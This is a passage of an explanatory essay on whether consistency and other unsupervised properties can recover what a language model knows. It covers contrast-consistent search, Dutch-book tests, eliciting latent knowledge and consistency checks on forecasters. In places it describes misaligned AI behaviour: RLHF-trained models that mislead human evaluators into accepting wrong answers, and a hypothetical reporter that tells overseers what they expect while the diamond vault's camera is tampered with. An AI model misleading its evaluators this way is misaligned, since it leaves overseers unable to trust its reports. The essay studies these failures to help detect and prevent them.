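# Can consistency and other unsupervised properties identify what is true in a language model?

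## The problem and the proposal

Large language models learn a great deal about the world by learning to predict text, but their answers are sometimes false. Developers usually address this by having people write correct answers for the model to copy or rate the answers it gives. Both methods require people who can tell which answers are correct. Unsupervised methods use no human labels or ratings of which statements are true. They look for a set of answers, or a pattern in the model's internal workings, that has the properties any true set of answers must have, such as being free of contradictions.

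The approach took its current form in December 2022 with *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, in which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used a method trained without labels to answer yes-or-no questions from a model's internal numbers. Collin Burns then wrote an essay, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits*, for researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In the discussion beneath it, Burns told Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center, that the aim was to take "the intersection of enough properties that we can uniquely identify the truth". Many sets of answers satisfy a single property such as consistency, and the hope is that each further property rules out some of them until only the truth remains.

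### Where human labels run out

A model that learns to imitate people also learns their mistakes. If enough people write that bats are blind, a model that imitates them well will write it too. Training on human ratings has a different flaw, because raters can reward wrong answers that look right. Burns and colleagues attribute both problems to the training objective rather than to a lack of capability, so they doubt that larger models alone will fix them.

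*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) supports the worry about ratings. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. The researchers trained models on question answering and programming, once with an ordinary, imperfect reward and once with a perfect reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Under the perfect reward, correctness rose while human approval rose only slightly or fell. Under the imperfect reward, approval rose much more, and so did the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers. On question answering, the model trained with the perfect reward had no incentive to explain its answers better, and evaluators who found its explanations unconvincing tended to mark themselves unsure. Approval on this task depended heavily on the explanation, which a model can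 make more convincing without getting the answer right.

Sometimes people cannot do the task. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. The annotators were right 60% of the time on the test examples, while a language model that learned from correct labels reached 80%. The annotators' labels contained no contradictions despite these errors, so consistency alone does not show that labels are true. The researchers could measure accuracy because the bloggers had stated their gender, but no such reference exists for the questions that motivate the research.

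A larger example comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A specialist may need much longer than three hours to read a research paper closely.

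About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The three withdrawn papers had none. A proof that passes this check needs no human rater, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because the natural numbers include zero in Lean. For around 38 of the 290 theorems released with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For the more than half of the manuscripts without Lean code, human judgement was the only check at the time. Mathematics is also the favourable case, because no proof checker exists for most questions of medicine or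 history, or for whether an AI system has concealed something.

Burns's essay describes a dilemma for a developer who trains a model to say what evaluators believe. The developer can limit the model to claims that people can assess, which leaves much of its knowledge unused, or let it go beyond them, in which case some of its claims will be false without anyone noticing.

### Labellings, base models, activations and probes

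A labelling assigns "true" or "false" to every statement in a set. The four statements "Cats are mammals", "Cats are not mammals", "Bats are blind" and "Bats are not blind" have sixteen possible labellings. A statement and its negation must have opposite labels, which rules out twelve of them. Four remain because the rule does not determine which statement in each pair is true.

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text and has had no training as an assistant. Given the words "Are bats blind? Answer:", it outputs a probability for each possible next word, "Yes" and "No" among them. On the way to that output it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. In the common linear form, a probe gives a statement x the probability

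p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b),

where φ(x) is the list of activations that the model computes while it reads x, θ is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A supervised probe gets its weights from statements whose labels people already know. An unsupervised probe has to get them from conditions such as the rule about negation. The model itself stays as it was in both cases.

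### What is true, what the model believes and what a human would say

One of the four surviving labellings is the truth: cats are mammals and bats are not blind. Another is what many people would say, that cats are mammals and bats are blind. It also gives each statement and its negation opposite labels. A truth-like feature is anything a model represents that meets the same consistency conditions as truth, and "what a human would say" causes most of the trouble.

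The model's beliefs are a separate target, and they could match either labelling. Burns uses "belief" loosely and without much philosophical commitment; his practical test is whether it would be fine to act as though the answers were true. To show why the notion is needed, he imagines a model that learns to predict news articles from their publication dates and becomes very good at predicting articles that nobody has written yet. It would hold information about the future that no person has, and nobody knows even in principle how to extract it. But Burns does not think the 2022 experiments show that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, and he guesses that the models' truth-like features correspond only very roughly to what a human would say is true.

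Most experiments do not separate these targets. Researchers score a method by how often it agrees with a benchmark's reference answers, which are supposed to be true. For "Cats are mammals", the truth, the typical human answer and any sensible model's belief are the same, so a method could score well on such questions by finding any of the three. Researchers can distinguish the truth from the human answer only with questions that people tend to get wrong, like the one about bats. Even a method that reads a model's beliefs perfectly will give false answers wherever the model is mistaken.

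The same distinction explains why Burns does not accept a base model's own answers as properly unsupervised. Nobody labelled the training text as true or false, so the outputs are unsupervised in a weak sense. But people wrote that text, and the model's answer to "Are bats blind?" predicts how such text continues. If the surrounding words resemble an internet forum full of folk wisdom, the best prediction may well be "Yes". This is why Burns and colleagues worked from activations rather than outputs. Activations are not guaranteed to avoid the problem, since they come from training on the same human text, and a feature for "what a human would say" is the kind of feature a good predictor of that text would need.

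### Eliciting latent knowledge

A year before Burns's essay, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presented the gap between a model's belief and the human answer as a research problem. Its example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. A predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure then picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a convincing fake or tamper with the camera so that the footage looks the same. To predict this footage correctly, the predictor must somehow register the fake or the tampering. The problem is to train a second component, the reporter, to use that information when someone asks whether the diamond is still in the room.

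The natural plan is to train the reporter on simple situations that people fully understand and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) call such plans easy-to-hard generalisation in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Christiano and colleagues show how this one could go wrong. They imagine that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's network might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human's has one for the location of the diamond. One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes the human's variable from the predictor's by scanning the points until it finds the diamond. Another, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions and predicts what a person who saw them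 would conclude. The two give identical answers in simple situations, so the training data cannot favour the translator, and any mistake in the human labels favours the simulator. When the SmartVault fools the camera, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Labels from people who know more than an onlooker are of limited help. A person could plan the tampering and then supply the labels. But a reporter could match those labels by simulating a very thorough onlooker who checks for every trick a person might devise. That reporter would still miss a trick that exploits physics no person understands.

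Christiano and colleagues want a solution that works even in the worst case. Their method is a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker looks for a possible situation, however unlikely, in which that strategy produces a dishonest reporter. One such situation is enough to reject the strategy. The breaker must describe a clear failure, in which the model understands the question and has the knowledge to answer correctly, but gives an unambiguously wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues set this strict standard because they fear that a strategy that works on human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another.

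### Burns's case for doing without labels

Burns addresses much the same problem but does not adopt that standard. He treats the problem as an empirical question about the networks that people actually train, and thinks a solution may have to exploit regularities that those networks happen to have but no theorem guarantees. He also assumes that the model is not trying to obscure its own representations. One commenter objected that such a solution would probably not be robust enough to train a model against. Burns agreed about the proposal as it stood, but thought that reading out the knowledge of a very capable model would still be major progress.

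His main argument for unsupervised methods is that experiments with them on today's models can show more about how they will work on later ones. Human feedback more or less suffices for a model that is at most as capable as people, but it becomes unreliable for a model well beyond them. If a method that depends on human feedback works on the first kind of model, that is little evidence that it will work on the second. A method without human labels uses the same inputs however capable the model is, so its success on questions that people can check is some evidence that it will work on questions they can't.

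The evidence is limited because the model may change even if the method does not. Burns guessed that a more capable model would represent its own view of what is true alongside the human one, so a search that worked when there was only one truth-like feature might return the wrong one. He expects such features to be few, so a few more unsupervised properties could identify the model's belief. Christiano raised a related reservation, that current models learn from text written at human level. He agreed that working without labels gives more scalable evidence, but thought it was mostly useful for validation. He argued that using whatever labels exist can only make a method more likely to work, but that if the method needs them to perform well, one should suspect overfitting. He thought the core question was how simply a model represents truth, whether or not anyone supplies labels. Burns replied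 with his phrase about the intersection of properties. Simplicity could be one of those properties, but he had others in mind, and he did not expect human oversight to help much in specifying them, even when extended with AI help through schemes such as debate and amplification.

Giving up labels also has a practical cost. As Canavan and colleagues point out, unsupervised methods are most useful where no reference answers exist, and in those places nobody can measure whether the method has worked. It may go on failing silently until the failure is catastrophic. That puts a good deal of weight on the properties themselves, and on knowing what each of them rules out. The candidates fall into four kinds:

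- logical and probabilistic consistency, meaning that the labels or probabilities break no rule of logic or probability;
- mutual predictability, meaning that a model can predict each label in a set well from all the others;
- simple internal representation, meaning that a small classifier, perhaps a linear probe, can read the feature from the model's activations;
- agreement between independent sources, meaning that sources with different reasons for error arrive at the same answers.

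## What logical and probabilistic consistency can settle

A rule of logic excludes some ways of labelling statements as true or false, and we can apply it without knowing which statements are true. We can partly work out how much such rules can settle by counting the labellings they leave.

### Counting the labellings that survive

Two unrelated statements, A ("Cats are mammals") and B ("Bats are blind"), can be combined into a third, "A and B". With the negation of each, there are six statements. Each can be labelled true or false, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible labellings.

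Once A, B and "A and B" have labels, the negation rule determines the labels of the other three statements, which leaves 2³ = 8 labellings. The rule for "and" makes "A and B" true exactly when both parts are true, which removes four of the eight. The remaining four correspond to the cases where both A and B are true, only A is true, only B is true, and neither is true.

No further rule of logic can eliminate any of the four labelings, because each describes a way the world could be, and the rules of logic hold in all of them. Adding more compounds, such as "A or B" or "if A then B", doesn't help either, because the labels of A and B already determine the label of every compound built from them. With n unrelated statements, 2ⁿ consistent labelings remain, which is about 10³⁰ for a hundred statements.

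Logic settles any statement that has the same label in every consistent labeling. In all four, "A or not A" is true and "A and not A" is false. For other statements, logic settles only which labels can occur together.

Rules about the world would remove more. "No bat is blind" would remove two of the four survivors, and a general rule such as "no fish is a bird" would similarly narrow a larger set. But someone has to know that the rule is true, so a method that relies on it uses a human judgement about the world, as several of the systems described below do.

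### Swapping every label

A method that uses only negation, such as contrast-consistent search, cannot distinguish the true labelling from one with every label swapped. The swapped labelling calls each true statement "false" and each false one "true", but every statement still has the opposite label from its negation, so the labelling passes every negation check despite being wrong about every statement.

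The rule for "and" usually can:

| A | B | "A and B" | The three labels after the swap | Does the swap obey the rule for "and"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false, false, false | yes |
| true | false | false | false, true, true | no |
| false | true | false | true, false, true | no |
| false | false | false | true, true, true | yes |

The swapped labels are consistent only if A and B are both true or both false. With ten statements and an "and" for every pair, they are consistent only if all ten statements are true or all ten are false, which is 2 of the 1,024 possible combinations. Adding the single compound "A and not A" rules out the swap in every case, because that compound is always false and the swap labels it true.

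So the symmetry is a weakness of negation pairs, not of logic as a whole. But the complete swap is only one of many wrong labellings, and removing the symmetry still leaves others that are consistent. For example, if someone changes only the label of "Bats are blind" and then updates every compound that contains it to match, the result breaks no logical rule.

### Many coherent systems

The coherence theory of truth, which holds that a statement is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs, has the same problem. The standard objection, which Bertrand Russell pressed in the early twentieth century, is that many coherent systems contradict one another. A novelist with enough imagination could invent a past that fits everything people now know but differs from what happened. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, describes a modern version, a "coherent flat-earther"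 whose beliefs about the shape of the earth are wrong but never contradict each other.

Defenders of the theory have a good reply. They always meant one particular coherent system, the one that people actually hold or would hold if inquiry went as far as it could, and it includes beliefs that experience forces on people. The past that the novelist invented doesn't compete with it because nobody has reason to believe the novel.

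I think... 

A speaker who begins with those words reports holding a belief, whether or not it coheres with others. The defenders' reply depends on such facts about what people believe. It excludes the novel because of where people's beliefs came from, so it adds a second property to coherence.

The same approach can be applied to a language model by starting from the answers it gives, which come from training on a great deal of text about the real world, and looking for the coherent system closest to them. This is reasonable if most of those answers are right. But it does not help distinguish the truth from "what a human would say", because the latter comes from the same text.

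### Bets and squared errors

Models often give probabilities instead of labels, and consistency then has a more exact meaning. For example, the probabilities of A and not-A must sum to 1. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.6 and not-A a probability of 0.5. Someone who bets by these probabilities would pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if A is true, and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if A is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor spends 1.10 to get back 1 and is certain to lose 0.10. The seller doesn't need to know anything about A to make this profit.

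A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a set of probabilities is open to a Dutch book if and only if no probability distribution over possible worlds fits it. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using this theorem to test language models without labels. Write pᵢ for the probability of statement i, bᵢ for the stake on it (negative for a bet against it), and wᵢ for its truth value in world w, 1 or 0. The measure of inconsistency is

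L(p) = max over b of [ min over w of Σᵢ bᵢ(wᵢ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The bettor chooses stakes totaling at most 1 to maximize profit in the worst possible world. In the example, the bettor stakes half a unit against each statement, for a certain profit of 0.05. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that L(p) is also the smallest distance the probabilities can move to become consistent. Here 0.6 moves to 0.55 and 0.5 moves to 0.45, a distance of 0.05 each.

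Because the theorem holds in both directions, if a set of answers scores zero, no other check on those answers could find a breach of the probability rules. But a forecaster can easily score zero without knowing anything. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a perfectly consistent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

De Finetti's other argument does without bets. Score each probability by its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and add up the scores:

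| Probabilities of A and not-A | Squared error if A is true | Squared error if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.620 | 0.020 |

Moving from the first row to the second lowers the error by 0.005 whether or not A is true. We can see why by plotting each pair of probabilities as a point. The consistent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the ends of the line represent the two possible worlds. The nearest point on the line to (0.6, 0.5) is (0.55, 0.45), and moving straight towards it brings the pair closer to both ends. Dragonevskiy proves more generally that the squared error falls in every possible world by at least the square of the distance moved.

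Moving inconsistent probabilities to the nearest consistent ones always reduces the total error, but it can increase the error of an individual answer. If A is true, the move raises the error of the answer about A from 0.16 to 0.2025 and lowers the error of the answer about not-A by slightly more. The argument also does not rank consistent pairs against each other, and moving to a different one can greatly increase the total error. The pair 0.1 and 0.9 is just as consistent as 0.55 and 0.45, but if A is true, its total error is about four times that of the model's original inconsistent pair.

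### Logical induction

Both arguments assume that someone knows how the statements are related. In mathematics, showing whether one statement follows from others may take a long proof. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, replaces perfect consistency with a standard that a computer can meet. An algorithm sets prices for mathematical sentences and revises them as a separate process gradually proves theorems. The algorithm meets the standard if no trader whose strategy a computer can run efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

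Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm exists, although it is far too slow to use. Its prices converge, and in the limit they obey the rules of probability. The price of a sentence goes to 1 if the axioms prove it and to 0 if they refute it. For sequences of theorems that a computer can list efficiently, the prices become high promptly, often before the proofs are found. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute end up with prices strictly between 0 and 1. "Bats are blind" would be one of those, unless the axioms included facts about bats.

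### Repairing a model's answers

Several systems apply the idea of the nearest consistent labelling to real models. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), an early example, used a question-answering model called Macaw. Macaw answered thousands of simple questions about 85 animals and plants and gave a confidence for each answer. Changing an answer carried a penalty that depended on the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" carried one that depended on the rule's weight. A program called a MaxSAT solver then looked for the labelling with the smallest total penalty.

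The solver raised consistency from about 72% to 96% and F1 from about 69 to 86. F1 is a measure of accuracy that rewards a model for accepting true statements and penalises it for accepting false ones. In one case, the model had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver rejected "vertebrate" because rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with many other answers, such as "a pine is a tree".

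The same mechanism can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. But it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice, and enough weak rules connected those traits with cats that the solver reversed the first answer.

Much of the gain was possible because Macaw's mistakes were mostly false statements that it accepted. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. One of the false ones was that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules that stop an animal from belonging to two categories are well suited to removing such errors. People had checked the rules for correctness, and the researchers set the rules' weights using 1,072 labelled facts. The experiment therefore tests consistency combined with human knowledge of categories, and is weaker evidence about consistency alone.

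Two systems from 2022 relied less on a fixed list of rules. ConCoRD used a second language model to judge which answers supported or contradicted each other, then ran a solver. Maieutic prompting had the model write explanations for and against a statement, then explanations of those, and looked for the most consistent way to label them all true or false. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari point out in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2025) that a solver can make answers agree within one run, but the same facts may get different labels in the next.

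### Checking answers that nobody can grade

A consistency check can find a conflict between answers without deciding which one to change, so it is useful even where nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) developed this idea for models that may be better than people at a task. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the check cannot show which.

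Fluri and colleagues' clearest case is chess, where programs already play far better than people. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling does not change who is winning. They generated 200,000 such positions for the engine Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In 0.6% of them, the ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. In a position from a master-level game, the engine put Black's chance of winning at 68%, recommended a move, and put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. The move let White force checkmate.

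Language models did much worse. GPT-4's forecasts broke the negation rule badly in about 11% of cases, and broke Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, in about 59%. Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Bad negation failures fell to about 3%, but the forecasts did not become consistent in general. Consistency across paraphrases became slightly worse, and consistency with Bayes' rule did not change significantly.

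*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more consistent language models also forecast more accurately. The researchers knew the outcomes of the questions, but those outcomes came after the models' training data ended. The study compared the models' results on ten consistency checks with their Brier scores, the average squared error of their forecasts. One check requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B). Inconsistency on this check had a correlation with error of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that did better on negation tended to be slightly less accurate.

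Some checks can be passed without any knowledge, which may explain part of the difference. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. Passing those two checks is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. The same forecaster fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

Andrews and Sarkar found a similar link in newer models. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's return the next day. The profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities ranged from about 0.002 to 0.2 per unit staked, while the models' Brier scores, which measure accuracy, all fell between 0.197 and 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Some models were trained on data from after the dates in question, which may have affected their Brier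 scores.

These correlations compare whole models, and a more capable model may be both more consistent and more accurate without one causing the other. In Paleka and colleagues' data, a model's error rate on a general knowledge exam also correlated with its forecasting error, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. They ran a better test of cause by building a forecaster that asked a model related questions, adjusted the answers to make them consistent, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. This made the forecaster more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. The result is compatible with the squared-error argument, which guarantees a gain across the whole set of answers but not on the one answer the forecaster returns.

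### Training a model to be consistent

A model can be trained to give consistent answers, so that they don't need repair afterwards. Calanzone and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the combinations of labels that obey a rule, and train the model to raise this total. For example, the rule might be "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", and the model might give "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" 0.5. If the two are treated as independent, the combination that breaks the rule, a flower that is not mortal, has a probability of 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45. The other combinations add up to 0.55, so the training penalty is −log 0.55, or about 0.60.

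The model can reduce this penalty by becoming either more confident that daffodils are mortal or less confident that they are flowers. Both changes satisfy the rule equally well, so Calanzone and colleagues supply some facts along with the rules.

Their results with the model LLaMA-2-7B show how far accuracy and consistency can separate:

| Training | Accuracy (F1) | Share of statement–negation pairs with opposite answers |
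|---|---|---|
| none | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| negation rule only | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| implications and supplied facts | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| all of these together | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Training on negation alone made the model more consistent but no more accurate. Training on implications and facts made it very accurate on the test statements, but it gave a statement and its negation the same answer almost every time. Combining the two kinds of training did well on both accuracy and consistency, but it depends on correct facts and rules. Calanzone and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method with false rules to steer a model towards conclusions of their choice.

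In a related experiment, Dragonevskiy trained a small model on labelled facts. One version added a penalty based on Dutch books, which applied whenever the model's probabilities for a statement and its negation, or for the same statement in two question formats, would let a bettor guarantee a profit. On new statements, the typical inconsistency on negation was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.33 without it. But two of the four training runs went wrong. The model could avoid the penalty by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, or by giving extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little relation to whether the statements were true.

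Dragonevskiy then added a term that pulled the probabilities of some statements towards their known truth values. Over ten runs, inconsistency stayed very low and accuracy on new facts was 85%, about the same as without the penalty. The extra term solved most of the problem, but it used labels. Training on consistency without labels would be risky, because nobody could tell a good run from a collapsed one by its consistency score.

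### What a failed check proves

Consistency does not prove correctness, as the flat-earther, the forecaster who always answers 50% and the one who expects every stock to rise by 150% show. Fluri and colleagues likewise note that there may still be bugs when their own checks find none. The claim that inconsistency proves an error is less secure.

If a model labels both a statement and its negation "true", one label must be wrong. If it instead gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, neither answer is false in that sense, but the conflict proves that other probabilities would have been more accurate whether or not the statement is true. Both conclusions also depend on the check being sound. Two supposed paraphrases may differ in meaning, and a researcher may misread the model's answers. Dragonevskiy had to discard a first set of results because a letter used for one of the answer options matched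 the start of the Russian word for "true", which reversed some answers.

Even a sound check finds errors in a model's answers, which may not be errors in what the model has learned. Dragonevskiy imagines a training text by two authors with recognisable styles, one who asserts A and one who denies it. A model that predicts this text perfectly might give A a probability of 0.8 after a passage in the first author's style and 0.2 after one in the second's. A bettor could exploit the difference, yet both numbers are correct predictions of what comes next. Andrews and Sarkar likewise treat consistency as a property of a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs in any meaningful sense. They found that a remark such as "my gut says the probability is around 70%" made one model much less consistent, while asking about all 14 events at once removed nearly all of its inconsistency. Hofweber,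 Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, argue that coherence norms apply to some language models but not others.

A passed check can still be evidence, but only against explanations that predicted a failure. A model that guesses at random will soon contradict itself, so a long run of consistent answers counts against guessing. It does not count against a coherent set of human mistakes. (Agreement between sources that err independently is another matter, but one model's answers to related questions all come from the same training.)

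Consistency checks can rule out some features that track human beliefs rather than truth, because people are not perfectly coherent. In a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people judged it more likely that a woman was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, although two claims together can't be more likely than either one alone. A feature that copied such errors would fail a probability check, but one that matched the beliefs of someone who thinks bats are blind, and reasons faultlessly from there, would pass every check.

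## Negation consistency inside the network: contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the rule about negation to a model's activations rather than its answers. It looks for a probe that gives opposite and confident answers to the "yes" and "no" versions of each question. The hope was that few features other than truth would pass this test.

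### The method step by step

CCS turns each yes-or-no question in a set into a contrast pair. For "Are bats blind?", the pair is "Are bats blind? Yes", written x⁺, and "Are bats blind? No", written x⁻. One of the two is correct, but CCS does not require knowing which. Other tasks use different answer words, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews.

The model reads both texts, and the researcher records its activations at the end of each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). The two lists of numbers should differ for two reasons: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is useful. To remove the effect of the final word, CCS subtracts from each list the average of its group:

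φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average over all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ the average over all the "No" texts. Burns and colleagues also rescaled each group, but found this less important. A linear probe then turns each result into a probability, p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b).

Here is one pair with made-up numbers, for a model with only two activations and a probe with weights θ = (0, 1) and constant b = 0:

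| | "Are bats blind? Yes" | "Are bats blind? No" |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (5.1, 0.61) | (−4.8, 2.85) |
| Group average | (5.0, 2.00) | (−5.0, 2.00) |
| After subtraction | (0.1, −1.39) | (0.2, 0.85) |
| Probability from the probe | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The first activation mostly records the final word, and the subtraction removes nearly all of it. The probe uses the second.

The two probabilities ought to add up to 1, and the consistency loss measures how far they are from doing so:

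L_cons = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² = (0.20 − 0.30)² = 0.01.

The confidence loss is small when at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0:

L_conf = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}² = 0.20² = 0.04.

Training adjusts θ and b to reduce the sum of the two losses, here 0.05, averaged over all the pairs. Burns and colleagues trained from ten random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged the two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

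p̃(q) = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))] = ½(0.20 + 0.30) = 0.25.

This is below 0.5, so the answer is "No".

Neither loss works alone. A probe that gives every text a probability of 0.5 has a consistency loss of zero, because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1. A probe that gives every text a probability of 0 has a confidence loss of zero, although it assigns no probability to either "Yes" or "No". When the two losses are added, the first probe scores 0.25 per pair and the second scores 1. The lowest possible score for a probe that gives every text the same probability is 0.2, which occurs at a probability of 0.4, so a probe that has learned something should score below 0.2.

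At best, CCS recovers a yes or no, because the probe's probabilities don't measure the model's uncertainty. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a probe with outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by moving them to 0.99 and 0.01, regardless of that uncertainty.

### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models: T5, UnifiedQA, T0, GPT-J, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. All six are far behind today's models. The ten datasets covered sentiment, topics, inference, story completion, common sense and questions about a passage. The main comparison was with zero-shot answers, meaning whichever answer the model's own output makes more probable. Because models often lean towards one word, the researchers also calibrated these answers by shifting the threshold until half of them fell on each side. As a ceiling, they trained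 a supervised probe on the correct labels. The averages leave out T0, which had already trained on nine of the ten datasets:

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Supervised probe | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS beat the calibrated answers by an average of 4 percentage points and was about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The difference in accuracy varied widely between models, with CCS gaining almost 13 points on T5 and losing about 2 on RoBERTa. CCS also closed only about a quarter of the gap between the calibrated answers and the supervised probe, so it missed much of the information that a linear probe could use.

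Further tests suggested that the probes found more than a quirk of one dataset. Probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained on each dataset separately. The researchers also set up DeBERTa so that its outputs would carry little information about the answer. CCS was right on 93.7% of Amazon reviews, compared with 71.6% for answers read from the outputs.

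The best-known result comes from misleading prompts, in which Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weak evidence that a model's activations can encode the right answer when its output is wrong. The prefix did little harm to the other models' answers, so they barely tested whether CCS resists misleading prompts. The researchers also found that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect, so the strange format, rather than the falsehoods, may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy. The result also depended on where they read the activations. CCS stayed accurate in the part of UnifiedQA that reads the question, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% in the part that produces the answer.

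### How labels entered the evaluation

Swapping every "Yes" and "No" preserves negation consistency, so the loss does not determine which answers count as "Yes". Burns and colleagues used the test labels to decide, computing the accuracy both ways and reporting the higher one. A probe that was right on 30% of a test set would therefore be reported as 70% accurate.

This takes only one bit of information from each test set, and the probe's weights are chosen without labels. In practice, one question with a known answer might be enough to determine the direction. Burns and colleagues also suggest using the rule for "and" to rule out the swap without labels. They did not test this, and it works only if the model represents the truth of compound statements in the same way.

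The choice matters more for how to read the scores. No CCS probe can score below 50%, so a score of 60% is less impressive for CCS than for a method that could also have scored 40%, such as zero-shot answering.

Burns and colleagues also used labels to balance every dataset so that each answer was correct equally often, which requires knowing the answers. The post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that training on unbalanced data can stop CCS from working.

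We would expect this from the subtraction step. Suppose that truth adds 1 to some activation and falsehood subtracts 1. If "Yes" is correct for half the questions, the average for the "Yes" texts is 0 and the subtraction changes nothing. If "Yes" is correct for 90% of them, the average is 0.8, and the true "Yes" texts keep only 0.2 of their signal. If "Yes" is always correct, the signal disappears. When nobody can answer the questions, nobody can check how often "Yes" is correct.

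CCS also needs someone to construct the pairs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, notes that even CCS requires datasets with clear positive and negative cases. Such datasets are easy to build for yes-or-no questions but harder to build for open-ended ones.

### Two theorems about the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss used in contrast-consistent search cannot lead the method to the truth by itself, although the method's name suggests that consistency does.

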